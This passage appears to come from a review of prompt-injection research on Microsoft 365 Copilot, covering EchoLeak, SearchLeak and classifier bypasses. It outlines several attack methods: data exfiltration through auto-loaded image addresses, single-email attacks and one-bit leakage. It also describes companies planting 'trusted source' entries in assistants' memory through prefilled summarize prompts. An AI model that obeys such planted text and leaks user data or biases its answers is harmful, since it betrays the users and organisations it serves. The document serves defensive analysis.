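EchoLeak used images to carry data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot a year after Rehberger thought this was no longer possible. His 2023 attack on Bard was a better predictor of how EchoLeak would get data out than any research on Copilot in 2024.

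ASCII smuggling turned out to matter less than its publicity suggested. EchoLeak, the font attack and SearchLeak loaded their addresses automatically, so the data didn't need to be disguised.

Zenity was also right that an outsider with no prior access could attack with a single email, and EchoLeak did not need the click that two of Zenity's three demonstrations had required. Zenity's method of leaking one bit may become more relevant as other ways of sending data out are blocked. Embrace The Red recommends a defense that Google and OpenAI already use, in which an assistant automatically opens only addresses that a search engine has already indexed. This would block an address containing a stolen password, but an attacker could still leak a little information by making the assistant choose between indexed pages.

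Bargury predicted that attackers would keep finding new wording as long as AI applications lacked a strong boundary between data and instructions. They did, and Ravia describes getting past the classifier as easy. Ravia doesn't say how long it took, so this doesn't confirm Bargury's estimate of a few hours. The prediction was also fairly safe, because many researchers were looking for such attacks and had good reason to publish them.

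His comparison with remote code execution looked exaggerated in 2024, partly because the attacker had to write every instruction in advance. But Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, reports that an attack through a document let an outsider read Copilot's answers and choose the next instruction.

The warnings about false answers are harder to judge. Permiso and Måløy showed that planted text could still corrupt Copilot's output in 2026, so the technical part of the warnings was right. But no known case has involved the predicted harm, such as a payment to a criminal's account. Barracuda's test supports Bargury's view that Copilot helps an intruder in a stolen account, though nobody has measured how much time it saves.

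The early work gave little attention to attacks through text typed by the user. Bargury's slides listed such text as a source an attacker could exploit, but only by tricking the user, and SearchLeak later reduced the trick to one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Most researchers also described only the ways to get data out that existed at the time, but several later ones came from features Microsoft had not yet added.

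### Signs of use outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence of real use involves advertising. Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to plant something in an AI assistant's memory. The links were usually behind a button for summarizing a page. Clicking it opened the assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons were already available.

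The entry point resembles SearchLeak's, but the companies' aim was closer to that of Jane's false announcement, because they wanted to influence later answers and took no data. The prompts targeted several assistants, not just Copilot, and Microsoft says their effectiveness varied. The study therefore shows that businesses tried to influence assistants' answers, but not how many people received biased advice.

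There is no comparable evidence of theft. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers, and the paper *EchoLeak* reports no use by criminals. Cato knows of no victims of ReLeak. Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, says that Permiso's findings don't indicate widespread exploitation. Vectra AI said in 2024 that attackers were already using Copilot through stolen accounts, but Vectra sells products to detect such attackers.

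Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak deserves some weight, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its records for requests like those in the attack. Ravia doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. Customers would have had much more trouble finding out, partly because of the gap in the audit log. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the victim's browser contacted only Microsoft's servers, which then contacted the attacker's. A company watching its network would therefore have seen traffic to Teams or Bing.
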